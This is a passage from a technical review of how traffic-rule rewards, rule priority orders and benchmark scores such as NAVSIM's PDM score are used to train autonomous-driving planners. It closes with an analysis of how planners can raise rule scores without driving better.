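The critic's inputs include the positions, speeds and lanes of nearby cars and the distance to the next no-overtaking sign, but not how long ago a car cut in. The critic therefore cannot reliably distinguish the three cases in the table at the start of this section, even though the reward for R_G1 depends on which case applies. At best, the critic can learn an average over the three cases.

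To see what the critics had learned, Huang and colleagues placed the ego vehicle at many points on the road and mapped the critics' estimates. With a no-overtaking sign at 300 m, the score of the planner without a critic changed abruptly at 250 m, the edge of its 50 m detection range. The critic's estimate began to fall 20 m earlier, at about 230 m. It also fell earlier in the left lane than in the right, which makes sense because a car there needs more time to move over.

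At 15 m/s, the starting speed in the simulated drives, the extra 20 m gives the car about 1.3 more seconds. But the critic received the distance to the sign from up to 100 m away, twice the conventional planner's range. With the same range, the conventional planner might have reacted just as early without any learning. The difference between the lanes is better evidence that the critic had learned to look ahead.

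For the safe-distance rule, the critic marked larger areas behind other cars as risky than the immediate rule score did, including parts of neighbouring lanes. Huang and colleagues interpret this as allowing for possible lane changes. The critic learned rule R_I2 poorly, and its estimates varied erratically across the map. They attribute this to the many interactions between vehicles that the rule involves, and suggest more data and longer training.

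The training curves don't clearly show whether the planner learned to follow the rules. For R_G1, the share of the variation in rewards that the critic could predict rose from 0 to about 0.9, but the average reward per drive fell early on from around 300 to 150 and stayed there. Huang and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause. For R_I6, the average reward rose from near 0 to 300, but this total includes the reward for progress. Huang and colleagues do not report how often the planner broke any of the rules, with or without the critic, so it is unknown whether the earlier warnings prevented violations.

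## What should training do when rules conflict?

A van has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane, and a solid line separates the lane from oncoming traffic. The lane is too narrow to squeeze past, so the ego vehicle can wait, hit the van or cross the line. *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions* (Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues, 2024) points out that German rules generally forbid crossing a solid line but make an exception when something blocks the lane. A formula without this exception treats the crossing as a violation like any other. The ego vehicle's learned behavior then depends on how training combines the rules' scores.

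### Sums, minimums and priority orders

Most losses and rewards are weighted sums of rule scores. The Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner fixes its weights in advance, and the reward in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) averages the scores of all rules that currently apply, without ranking them.

Suppose a policy loses 1 point for every 0.1 s it spends over the solid line and 30 points for a collision. Going round the van means 4 seconds over the line, which loses 40 points. Staying in the lane and scraping along the van loses only 30, so training favours the collision, as it favoured a crash over a long wait in the earlier example. Raising the collision penalty to 50 points fixes this case, but training would still favour hitting a longer obstacle that takes 6 seconds to pass, because going round it loses 60.

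STL's "and" takes the lowest rule score instead of adding the scores. Suppose the car must go 1 m over the line to pass safely, while staying in the lane would make it overlap the van by 0.8 m. The crossing scores −1.0 and the collision −0.8, so taking the minimum also ranks the collision higher. The minimum also leaves out all but the worst violation, so the crossing scores −1.0 whether the car keeps to the speed limit or exceeds it by 0.9 m/s.

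A strict priority order, also called a lexicographic order, avoids both problems. It ranks two plans by the most important rule and uses the next rule only if they tie. If avoiding collisions comes first, spending less time over the line can never make up for a collision.

Such an order is hard to optimise by gradient descent because the best plan can change abruptly. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, converted it into a single reward for N rules, with rule 1 the most important:

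reward = sum over all rules i of [ a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N ]

The step function is 1 if the plan satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. Veer and colleagues set a to 2.01 and scale each robustness ρᵢ to lie between about −1 and 1. With two rules, satisfying the more important one earns about 4.04 points and satisfying the other earns 2.01. The bonus for each rule is larger than the total that lower-priority rules can add. The last term distinguishes between plans that satisfy the same rules.

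To make the reward differentiable, Veer and colleagues replace the step with a steep S-shaped curve, which is almost flat away from the threshold. If the plan violates the top rule by 0.5, the curve contributes a slope of about 0.00004, while the last term contributes 0.5 for each rule. Gradient descent then pushes equally hard on both rules, regardless of their order. Close to the threshold, the slope for the top rule rises to about 30.

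Veer and colleagues found that this reward has many local maxima, where gradient descent can get stuck. Their planner therefore scores 7,776 sequences of simple manoeuvres and uses the gradient only to refine the best one. A network trained on the gradient alone would have no such search to find a good starting point.

### Rulebooks

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) introduced a more flexible way to order rules for nuTonomy's self-driving cars. Each rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule could measure how long the car exceeds the limit, so a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible.

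A rulebook ranks these rules but can leave some pairs unranked. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. If the rulebook ranks every pair, this comparison is the strict priority order. Engineers can also give several rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum.

One of Censi and colleagues' examples is a blocked lane. The top rule is not to get stuck behind the obstacle, the bottom rule is to take a short path, and between them are rules to stay in the lane and keep clear of the obstacle. If these middle two are unranked, every plan that gets past is better than stopping, but the rulebook doesn't determine whether to pass close by or cross the lane boundary. When the researchers ranked lane keeping higher, nuTonomy's planner stayed in the lane and passed too close to a stationary vehicle. When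 they ranked clearance higher, it crossed the boundary.

The order of the rules can also determine which vehicle the car hits. In another test, a vehicle suddenly appeared in each lane about 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, too close for the car to stop in time. With a single collision rule, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When the rules gave priority to avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle coming the wrong way.

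Censi and colleagues argue that regulators, not engineers, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate. Their rulebooks had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups.

### Relaxing a rule when the lane is blocked

Bogdoll and colleagues built a rulebook into a reinforcement-learning reward. They created 1,000 scenarios in the CARLA simulator, each with an 80 m route and an object blocking the lane, and used 800 for training. The policy receives an overhead image of the scene.

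The reward has three rules: always avoid collisions, always stay in the lane and always stay on the road. A planned trajectory incurs a penalty if any part of it breaks a rule, and the lane and road penalties grow with the distance travelled. Each rule normally has a coefficient of 1. When the car approaches an obstacle, the lane and road coefficients drop to 0.1, while the collision coefficient stays at 1.

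This is still a weighted sum, although the weights now depend on the situation. A long enough detour could still receive a larger penalty than a collision, but it would have to be ten times as long as before.

Bogdoll and colleagues trained two existing algorithms: DreamerV3, which learns a model of its surroundings and trains inside it, and Rainbow, which learns the value of each action directly. The blocked lanes appeared after 3,000 training steps of ordinary driving. Neither algorithm mastered the task when it controlled steering and acceleration directly, and relaxing the penalties made no clear difference.

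DreamerV3 did much better when it chose only a sideways offset and a separate program turned that offset into a smooth trajectory. With this change, relaxing the penalties improved performance further. Bogdoll and colleagues report training curves but no final success rates, though no version succeeded every time. In most failures, the car returned to its lane too early.

The new form of output therefore seems to have mattered more than the rulebook, possibly because the 60 points for finishing in the correct lane gave the policy a strong incentive to go round the obstacle even at the full penalties. The reward also relied on a simulator signal that an obstacle was near. In real traffic, a system would have to distinguish a broken-down van from the last car in a queue at a red light.

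### Keeping the priorities separate during learning

*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) also uses a rulebook to set the weights in a sum. But if a drive ends in a collision, only the collision term counts at that step, so progress or comfort cannot offset it there.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) objects that both approaches still reduce the rulebook to one number before the policy learns from it. Its network predicts separate future rewards for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, ranked in that order. It discards actions that are worse for safety by more than a set tolerance, compares the remaining ones on risk, and continues down the list. Without the tolerance, a tiny gain in clearance would outrank any amount of progress, and the car might never move.

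They tested the method at simulated junctions without traffic signals. These are the results in the densest traffic:

| Method | Successful drives | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, one network | 43.4% | 53.8% |
| Weighted sum, ensemble | 49.8% | 48.5% |
| Separate predictions, averaged | 39.1% | 60.4% |
| Priority order, tolerance 0.4 | 45.5% | 51.2% |
| Priority order, tolerance 0.2 | 63.7% | 35.3% |
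| Priority order, tolerance 0.2, not used in training | 61.2% | 33.5% |

With a tolerance of 0.4, the priority order did no better than the weighted sums, so engineers still have to tune the tolerance, and the results are sensitive to it. Using the order in training as well as for choosing actions slightly raised the success rate but did not reduce collisions. Each method had only three training runs, and the success rates of the weighted sums varied by more than 16 percentage points. The safest version still crashed in a third of the drives.

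### Planning with an exact order

A conventional planner can follow a priority order more closely. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, divide the violation of each STL rule into a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single whole number. In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding collisions comes first, then making progress, then staying in the lane:

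score = 32 × collision level + 4 × progress level + lane level

| Plan | Collision | Progress | Lane | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in the lane, little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The lowest score is best. Progress has levels from 0 to 6 and the lane rule from 0 to 3, so together they can add at most 27 points, less than the 32 for a collision. This is a weighted sum too, but it preserves the rules' priority order because each violation has a maximum level.

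The order is exact only for the levels, not for the original values. The plan that gets furthest ranks below the other plan that does not return, because their progress falls in the same level and the lane rule breaks the tie. Halder and colleagues accept this because a strict comparison of the original values would rank plans by negligible differences. For example, a plan with violations of 3.005 and 100, in priority order, would rank above one with 3.006 and 2.

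They also changed the robustness score. The standard score for "always stay in the lane" depends only on the worst moment, so a car that returns to its lane can get the same score as one that doesn't. Their version also depends on how long the violation lasts.

On 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules, the planner took an average of 0.38 s per plan. Optimising the rules one after another took 4.9 s and found no valid plan in 51.3% of scenarios. The faster method samples possible control sequences, so it can miss the best plan.

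A planner can follow a priority order exactly even when the order is wrong. The 12-rule list ranks staying in the lane above keeping to the schedule, the reverse of the three-rule example. Under the 12-rule list, the ego vehicle would wait behind the van for as long as passing required leaving the lane.

A trained network would have to reproduce the planner's choice without comparing hundreds of candidates. That choice can jump from staying in the lane to crossing the line when the van sticks out a few centimetres further. Networks tend to smooth over such jumps, and a path halfway between the two options could hit the van. The score cannot serve directly as a differentiable loss because it changes only in whole steps. It could be used to select examples for the network to copy, or as a reinforcement-learning reward.

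As a reward, however, this score would not preserve the priority order when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose passing the van scores 5 if all goes well and 37 if it ends in a collision, where lower is better. With a 10% chance of a collision, the average is 8.2, which beats the 20 for staying behind the van. A policy trained on the average would take that risk, even though avoiding collisions has the highest priority. Ranking the probability of a collision first would have the opposite problem, because the policy would wait whenever passing was even slightly riskier.

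### Learning the trade-off from human drivers

Engineers can infer the trade-off from what people do instead of choosing it by hand. *ScenicRules* (2026) describes a method that swaps the priorities of rule groups to bring a rulebook closer to human preference labels. The reordered rulebooks agreed with the labels significantly better than the original.

In *Learning-Based Model Predictive Control under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Cho and Oh keep the rules and learn how strictly to apply each one. For every rule, their method predicts the lowest robustness an expert driver would accept in the current situation. If this slack margin is negative, the planner may break the rule by up to that amount.

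The method was tested on a simulated road with an obstacle in the lane and a double yellow line. The margin for the line was positive when an oncoming car was close, so the ego vehicle had to stay in its lane, and negative when the other car was far away or had passed, so the ego vehicle could cross. A fixed weight cannot change with the oncoming car's position. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the method sets the margin to zero, so the planner must obey the rule.

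*FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) learns its rules from human drives in nuPlan. It starts with 83 hand-designed predicates about traffic conditions and driving plans. Training chooses the thresholds and the logical operators that connect the predicates, so that the human drives score highly. A formula that is always true would score best, so training also tightens the thresholds and favours "and" over "or". When the researchers removed either of these measures, every learned rule was trivial.

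The learned rules were used to choose among 15 candidate plans in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator. With traffic that reacted to the ego vehicle, the rules scored 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.91 for expert-written rules and 0.81 for a neural network that scores plans.

One learned rule accepts a plan that exceeds the speed limit if the car overtakes at some point. The method assumes that the recorded drivers behaved correctly, so it cannot distinguish a legal exception from a common offence, such as the speeding in nuPlan's recordings. A higher simulator score does not show that an exception is legal either, because the score combines rule compliance with safety, progress and comfort. Cho and Oh's method also cannot distinguish legal exceptions from common offences. In a simulation based on a Los Angeles motorway, its learned margins let the car break the speed limit, probably because another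 car was approaching fast from behind.

Cho and Oh reply that drivers sometimes have to break rules, for example to get past an illegally parked car. Halder and colleagues add that a plan satisfying every rule may not exist, because other drivers break rules or the formulas are too restrictive. The German motorway recordings partly support this, since most vehicles broke at least one of the rules tested.

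This is a good argument for allowing exceptions, but not for copying every exception drivers make. Getting past a broken-down van may require crossing the line, whereas overtaking rarely requires speeding. A method that learns only how far people depart from a rule can't distinguish the two, so someone still has to decide which rules may be broken. Cho and Oh do this for one rule by keeping the margin for hitting the obstacle at or above zero. Censi and colleagues similarly rank learned parameters below the safety rules in the rulebook. Halder and colleagues would have a safety operator or an automated check approve each deliberate violation, with a fail-safe manoeuvre if approval is refused.

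## What do rule rewards achieve on large end-to-end driving models?

Most of the planners described so far receive a ready-made list of lanes, signs and nearby road users. An end-to-end driving model turns camera images directly into a trajectory or a control command. Many recent ones build on a vision-language model, a large network pretrained on images and text. Engineers usually train the driving model to imitate recorded drives, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning. The reward for fine-tuning can come from traffic rules written in logic, but more often it is a benchmark score that covers only a few rules.

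### Learning from a group of plans

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the AI company DeepSeek introduced for language models, is a reinforcement-learning method that works without a critic. The driving model generates several plans for the same scene, and a program scores each of them. Training then makes plans with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The strength of the push depends on the plan's advantage:

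advantage = (reward of the plan − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The gradient passes through the probability of generating each plan, not through the plan's score. In *FocusDrive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) have their model write the trajectory as text, so a plan's probability follows from the probabilities of its words and digits. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) use a model that outputs one throttle value and one steering value. They sample four candidate actions from a bell curve centred on these values, and the curve gives each action's probability.

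Two safeguards keep the updates small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a plan's probability by more than a set fraction at a time, and a penalty grows as the model moves further from its imitation-trained version.

Dagda and colleagues score each applicable rule +1 if the action satisfies it and −1 if it does not. They average these scores, add 0.05 times the share of rules satisfied, and subtract the squared distance from the expert's action. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a zebra crossing, a speed rule and a priority rule apply, and the expert chose a throttle of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows four candidate actions with the same steering as the expert's, and their advantages under GRPO and two variants.

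| Throttle | Rules satisfied | Rule reward | Imitation penalty | Total | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Both | 1.05 | 0.01 | 1.04 | +0.92 | +1.85 | +0.86 |
| 0.0 | Both | 1.05 | 0.09 | 0.96 | +0.84 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| 0.5 | Speed only | 0.03 | 0.04 | −0.02 | −0.21 | +0.32 | −0.20 |
| 0.8 | Neither | −1.00 | 0.25 | −1.25 | −1.55 | −3.16 | −1.43 |

GDPO normalises the rule reward and the imitation penalty separately before combining them, which gives both the same influence. In this example, GDPO makes the third action more likely because it is close to the expert's, even though the car does not yield to the pedestrian. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

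This division matters most when the candidates all score the same on the rules. If all four broke both rules, only their imitation penalties would differ. GRPO would divide these small differences by their small standard deviation, so the advantages would still range from +0.95 to −1.65. Under Dr. GRPO they would range from +0.09 to −0.15, so the scene would have little effect on the model.

### Three Highway Code rules as a reward

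Dagda and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters. It receives a front-camera image, the car's speed and other measurements as text, and a navigation instruction. They first trained it on about 20,000 images from the CARLA simulator, collected while a rule-based program drove, and then ran 15 rounds of reinforcement learning.

To check the rules, a second vision-language model turns each image into true-or-false statements, such as whether the road is wet. A logic program works out from these which rules apply and how strict they are. A simple vehicle model then projects the car's motion a short way ahead for each candidate action. The rules come from the UK Highway Code:

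| Provision | Encoded check |
|---|---|
| Rule 125, safe speed | The speed is no higher than the lowest of four limits, set by road layout, other road users, weather and visibility |
| Rule 126, following distance | The gap is at least the normal stopping distance times the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle |
| Rule H, hierarchy of road users | The car starts to slow down when it has to give way to pedestrians or cyclists in certain situations at junctions and crossings |

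The rules use first-order logic, which describes objects and their relations, and the checks contain little about time beyond the short projection. The car passes the priority check as soon as it starts to slow down, whereas an STL formula with "until" could require it to stop, or to wait until the pedestrian has crossed.

Dagda and colleagues ran training three times for each method and tested the models on about 3,600 held-out images. A rule score of +1 means the model satisfied the rule in every image where it applied, and −1 means it satisfied the rule in none of them.

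| Measure | Imitation only | GRPO | GDPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall pass rate | 92.9% | 97.3% | 97.4% | 97.6% |
| Speed score | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Following-distance score | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Priority score | −1.00 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Average throttle error | 47.4% | 21.2% | 20.8% | 19.2% |
| Average steering error | 18.7% | 9.2% | 7.1% | 5.4% |

The pass rates of the three reinforcement-learning methods are too close to rank, since each varied by about half a percentage point between runs. Dr. GRPO did best on the priority rule, with no violations in the test images, though this doesn't prove that its true violation rate is zero. It trained without the penalty for drifting from the imitation model, so its advantage may not come from its different formula.

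The overall pass rate is a poor measure of compliance with the priority rule. The imitation-only model broke that rule every time it applied and still had an overall pass rate of 92.9%, so the rule can have accounted for at most about 7% of the total.

Following distance barely improved. Dagda and colleagues attribute this to the many outside factors, such as the speed of the car in front. The reward may also contribute, because a car that starts far too close will still be too close at the end of a short projection, however hard it brakes. All four candidates then score −1, and only the imitation penalty distinguishes them. A robustness score would still favour the candidate that leaves the largest gap relative to the required gap.

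### How much did the rule reward contribute?

Dagda and colleagues also trained Dr. GRPO with one rule at a time missing from the reward. These are the violation rates on the test images:

| Rules in the reward | Priority | Speed | Following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.0% | 0.1% | 5.9% |
| Without priority | 6.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Without speed | 5.4% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
| Without following distance | 4.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% |

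Reinforcement learning reduced the model's violations of the priority rule from 100% to 6.1% even without a reward for giving way. The rate was only slightly lower when the reward included giving way but left out either of the other rules. Most of the improvement on this rule therefore did not depend on rewarding it.

One possible cause is the speed rule, which can set a lower limit when other road users are near. Another is the imitation penalty, which kept comparing the model's actions with the expert's during reinforcement learning. The imitation-only model had hardly learned when to slow down. Its throttle was off by an average of 47% of the full range, while a model that always chose half throttle could never be off by more than 50%. The reinforcement-learning stage more than halved the imitation-only model's error.

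Dagda and colleagues argue that better imitation cannot explain the gains in rule compliance, because removing a rule hardly changed the throttle and steering errors. But every version they trained had the imitation penalty and at least two rules. A control trained with only the imitation penalty would show how much the rules added, as the rule-free control did for the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner.

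The largest reported gain on the speed rule is also doubtful. Compliance on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%, but the researchers describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather. The image model probably misclassified some wet roads as icy, and the driving model learned to slow down for ice that was not there. Because the same program computes the reward and the test score, both count such a mistake as correct driving.

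Dr. GRPO, the best variant, was also the most cautious. On straight roads, it braked in 38.7% of its actions, compared with about 30% for the other two methods, and acceleration fell from around 10% to 4%. Slowing down helps with all three rules, the reward has no term for reaching the destination, and only the imitation penalty discourages unnecessary braking. The model was evaluated offline by predicting its next five actions from recorded images. Because the car never carried out these actions, it is unknown whether the model would drive lawfully over a whole route or would only drive slowly.

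### The PDM score

The more common reward comes from *NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for planners that use real camera images. Its PDM score takes its name from the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner that ranks its own candidate trajectories this way. A planner submits one four-second trajectory per scene. A simulator drives it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, and then computes:

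PDM score = collision × road × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort) / 12

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and papers usually multiply the final score by 100. The collision term is 0 if the car causes a crash with another road user and 0.5 if it hits a static object. The road term is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area. The progress term measures how far the car gets relative to what the rule-based planner could safely achieve. The time-to-collision term is 0 if the car would soon hit something if it held its speed and heading.

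A smooth, safe plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores (4 + 5 + 2)/12, or 0.92. A plan that leaves the road scores 0, however much progress it makes. Multiplication thus works like a top-priority rule, but it doesn't rank the violations, so leaving the road by a few centimetres scores 0, the same as hitting a pedestrian. If every plan in a GRPO group scores 0, all the advantages are 0, and the model learns nothing from that scene.

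The original score ignores traffic lights and stop signs. *Hydra-MDP++* (2025) added terms for traffic lights, lane keeping and the consistency of successive plans, because the original terms could lead to unsafe behaviour. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, included these in the second version of NAVSIM:

extended score = collision × road × direction × traffic light × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·lane keeping + 2·comfort + 2·consistency) / 16

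Running a red light now reduces the score to 0, and driving the wrong way halves it or reduces it to 0. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) describes lane keeping as a penalty for straying too far from the lane centre for too long. This penalty can remove at most an eighth of the score and does not apply at junctions.

The traffic-light term has had little influence on the rankings. In a comparison by Xing, Ke and colleagues (2026), in *Vault*, every planner scored between 99.6 and 99.9 on it. A network with no cameras scored 99.6, even though it receives only the car's own motion and a navigation command and cannot know the colour of a light. Few test scenes can therefore involve a real risk of running a red light. If the training scenes are similar, nearly all plans in a group score 1 on this term, and the model can learn little from it.

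Some papers, including one by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), call NAVSIM a closed-loop test. *S2Planner* (2026) explains that this is misleading for the first version because the planner commits to one trajectory and never has to respond to the results. Cao and colleagues added a second stage with artificial camera images from positions the car might have reached after four seconds. The planner makes a new plan from each position, and the plans from positions nearest to where its first plan ended count most. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores, compared with 70% for a single stage. But this comparison left out the traffic-light, lane-keeping and consistency terms because the closed-loop simulator did not support them.

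### Excusing what the human driver did

The second version of NAVSIM also has a filter that gives the planner full marks for a rule in any scene where the recorded human driver broke that rule. Cao and colleagues added the filter so that planners would not lose points for labelling errors or for justified manoeuvres, such as briefly entering the opposite lane to get round an obstacle.

The filter works correctly for the broken-down van in the previous section, because a planner can cross the line without a penalty if the human did. But it does not check why the human broke the rule. If the driver cut a corner out of habit, every planner can do the same without a penalty. The filter also waives the rule for the whole scene, so a planner that stays in the opposite lane long after passing the van loses nothing on the direction term. In GRPO, all plans for such a scene get the same score for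 the waived rule, so training cannot favour plans that follow that rule more closely.

Changes to the filter can affect which planner appears better. *DriveFuture* (2026) reports separate scores from before and after a correction to the filter. Xing and colleagues list both scores for DiffusionDrive, an imitation-trained planner, and for DiffusionDriveV2, which adds reinforcement learning. DiffusionDriveV2 scored higher with the original filter (85.5 to 84.7) but lower with the corrected one (87.5 to 88.2). With differences this small, whether reinforcement learning appears to help depends on the filter version.

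*When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious failure. In one software setup, a planner that drives straight ahead and ignores all other road users scored 79.6, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0.

The cause was a numerical error. NAVSIM recalculates a trajectory's speeds before simulating it, and with certain versions of the software libraries, this put simulated cars kilometres off the road, including the human drivers' cars. Because the human replay failed the road, direction and lane-keeping checks in almost every scene, the filter gave all planners full marks on those checks. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human replay scored 88.9 and the blind planner 13.3.

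They do not recommend dropping the filter, because it also removes undeserved penalties. They suggest that researchers report their software versions and how often the filter turns a failure into a pass. Published papers rarely describe the software in enough detail to show whether this error affected their results.

### Planners trained on the PDM score

FocusDrive uses the PDM score as the entire reward for GRPO. Before planning, its model names an important object in the scene and gives its location in the image. The reward depends only on the final trajectory, but GRPO adjusts the probabilities of all of the model's output, including this reasoning.

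Vault, the planner by Xing and colleagues, uses the score to collect training examples. During training, the model generates many trajectories for each scene and adds those with a perfect score to a pool. It then learns to imitate both these trajectories and the human driver's. On the road, it generates 1,024 candidates, and a second network picks the one with the highest predicted score. The table shows results on the first version of NAVSIM.

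| Version | PDM score | Collision | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the human only | 93.9 | 98.7 | 91.8 | 99.9 |
| Imitates one high-scoring trajectory | 93.8 | 98.3 | 93.0 | 99.3 |
| Imitates the human and the pool | 94.6 | 99.0 | 92.9 | 99.0 |
| Human driver | 94.8 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 99.9 |

The pool added 0.7 points. This gain is probably not due to chance, since the full version's score varied by less than 0.1 across five training runs. Every version chose its trajectory using the network that predicts the PDM score, so the 0.7 points do not measure the whole effect of training on that score.

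Of the individual terms, progress rose the most, and the road term did not change. In two test scenes, Vault overtook the vehicle ahead by passing it on the right, while the human driver stayed behind it. The PDM score has no term for overtaking, so a manoeuvre like this can get a full score even where it is illegal.

In *RAPiD*, Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) used a modified PDM score to speed up Diffusion Planner, the model that the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner also builds on. Diffusion Planner receives maps and object positions instead of camera images, so it is not an end-to-end model. The modified score serves as the reward and includes the speed limit and the distance to vehicles ahead. They trained a critic on this reward, then used the critic to guide the training of a faster planner and to choose among that planner's candidate trajectories.

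The new planner took 18 ms per decision, compared with 101 ms for the original. Its closed-loop scores in nuPlan were about the same as the original's when other vehicles did not react to it, and competitive when they did. The rule reward thus helped preserve driving quality in a much faster planner, but did not clearly make the driving more lawful.

### What could temporal logic add?

Neither version of the PDM score has a term for the speed limit, which is why Reddy and colleagues needed a modified version. Neither checks stop signs either, so a car that rolls through one at an empty junction can still get a full score. An STL formula can require the car to stop first.

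The time-to-collision term is also a poor substitute for a following-distance rule. Like the collision cost of the Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner, it permits tailgating when both cars drive at the same speed. A car driving 5 m behind another at 108 km/h can receive the full score on this term, although the German safe-distance formula requires about 11 m.

Temporal logic could also replace the human-reference filter with explicit exceptions. A formula could permit crossing the line only while something blocks the lane, and require the car to return within a set time. The planner could then pass the van even if the recorded driver had waited, and it would not be rewarded for copying an unnecessary violation. Someone would still have to write the exceptions and provide a way to detect when they apply.

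Adding such formulas to NAVSIM would not be enough, because its scenes are short. The standard input covers at most the past 1.5 seconds, which is too little to apply the German rule's 3-second exception after a cut-in. The plan covers only the next four seconds, and a car may not reach the stop line in that time. Training on these rules would require longer scenes and some form of memory, such as the stages of a reward machine.

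No published experiment appears to have compared a temporal-logic reward with the PDM score on the same end-to-end driving model. *Bridging Perception and Planning* (2025) deals with end-to-end planning for STL tasks, and Dagda and colleagues compared rule rewards only with imitation and with each other. A fair comparison would give three copies of one imitation-trained model the same amount of further training, one on imitation alone, one on the PDM score, and one on the PDM score plus temporal rules. The test would need closed-loop drives long enough for the temporal rules to matter, and a rule checker not used in training.

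## Does a higher rule score mean better driving?

A higher rule score does not necessarily mean better driving, because training pushes a planner towards anything that raises the score. A planner can raise its score without driving better by avoiding the situations a rule covers or by hardly moving. It can also exploit differences between the formula and the law, or errors in the program that checks the rules.

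### Avoiding the situation a rule covers

A car can satisfy the rule "if a car is ahead in my lane, keep a safe distance" by leaving the lane. If the ego vehicle overlaps the car ahead sideways by 0.5 m and is 2 m too close, the negated premise scores −0.5 and the conclusion scores −2. The rule's score is the higher of the two, −0.5, so the exact gradient acts only on the premise, and training pushes the ego vehicle sideways out of the lane. Braking doesn't raise the score until it has made up 1.5 m of the missing distance. Smoothing with log-sum-exp barely helps, because the premise still gets 82% of the gradient at β = 1 and nearly all of it at β = 10.

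Changing lanes may be sensible, but this score doesn't depend on whether the next lane is free. An engineer can hold the premise fixed when computing the gradient, so that only a larger gap improves the score. But then the planner gets no credit for a safe lane change either. The reward that Dagda and colleagues used has a similar safeguard. The current scene determines which rules apply, and all candidate actions share that scene, so none can gain by making a rule irrelevant.

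A rule whose premise never holds is satisfied whatever the planner does. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) calls this "antecedent failure", a form of vacuous satisfaction. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) measures it in trained policies. In one example, a policy must cross a grid to a goal without falling into a hole, and if it steps on an activation square, it must later visit a reset square. Two routes reach the goal in eight moves and satisfy both requirements, but one visits both squares and the other avoids the activation square, so the reset rule never applies.

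To distinguish them, Bacchiani replaces "visit the reset square" with a condition that is always false. The route that avoids the activation square still satisfies the changed formula, so its success did not depend on the reset rule. The vacuity score is the share of successful runs that still satisfy the changed formula. For the distance rule, an engineer would replace "safe distance" with "false". If 90 of 100 compliant drives still satisfied the changed rule, only the other ten would provide evidence about following distance.

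Those 90 drives might have been on empty roads. Bacchiani therefore also calculates the lowest vacuity that any sufficiently compliant policy could achieve in the same environment. Vacuity above this minimum comes from the policy's choices. The calculation relies on small, fully known environments, so an engineer could probably only estimate the minimum for a driving simulator.

Retraining without a rule is a less reliable test of whether the rule mattered. Bacchiani proves that a policy that always satisfies the full formula is also optimal for a weaker version, such as one with a rule removed, provided the reward depends only on whether the formula is satisfied. A difference between the two trained policies may then be due to chance.

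### A car that hardly moves

A parked car satisfies many rules. It keeps to the speed limit, stays in its lane and meets the German safe-distance rule with any gap, because the formula requires a gap of zero or less at zero speed. Training can move a planner partway towards this behaviour. For example, the best model in Dagda and colleagues' study braked more often than the others.

The usual remedy is to reward progress. *Balancing Progress and Safety* ranks progress alongside driving risk, because a policy with too little weight on progress may learn never to move. It also applies no penalty when a drive ends by running out of time, so that the car can wait for others at a junction. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025), adding a progress reward substantially raised the overall driving score, to 82.4, but some of the increase was automatic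 because progress is part of that score.

Progress rewards can be exploited too. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car rewarded for speed or distance travelled can earn that reward while driving away from its destination. They recommend measuring distance along the route instead.

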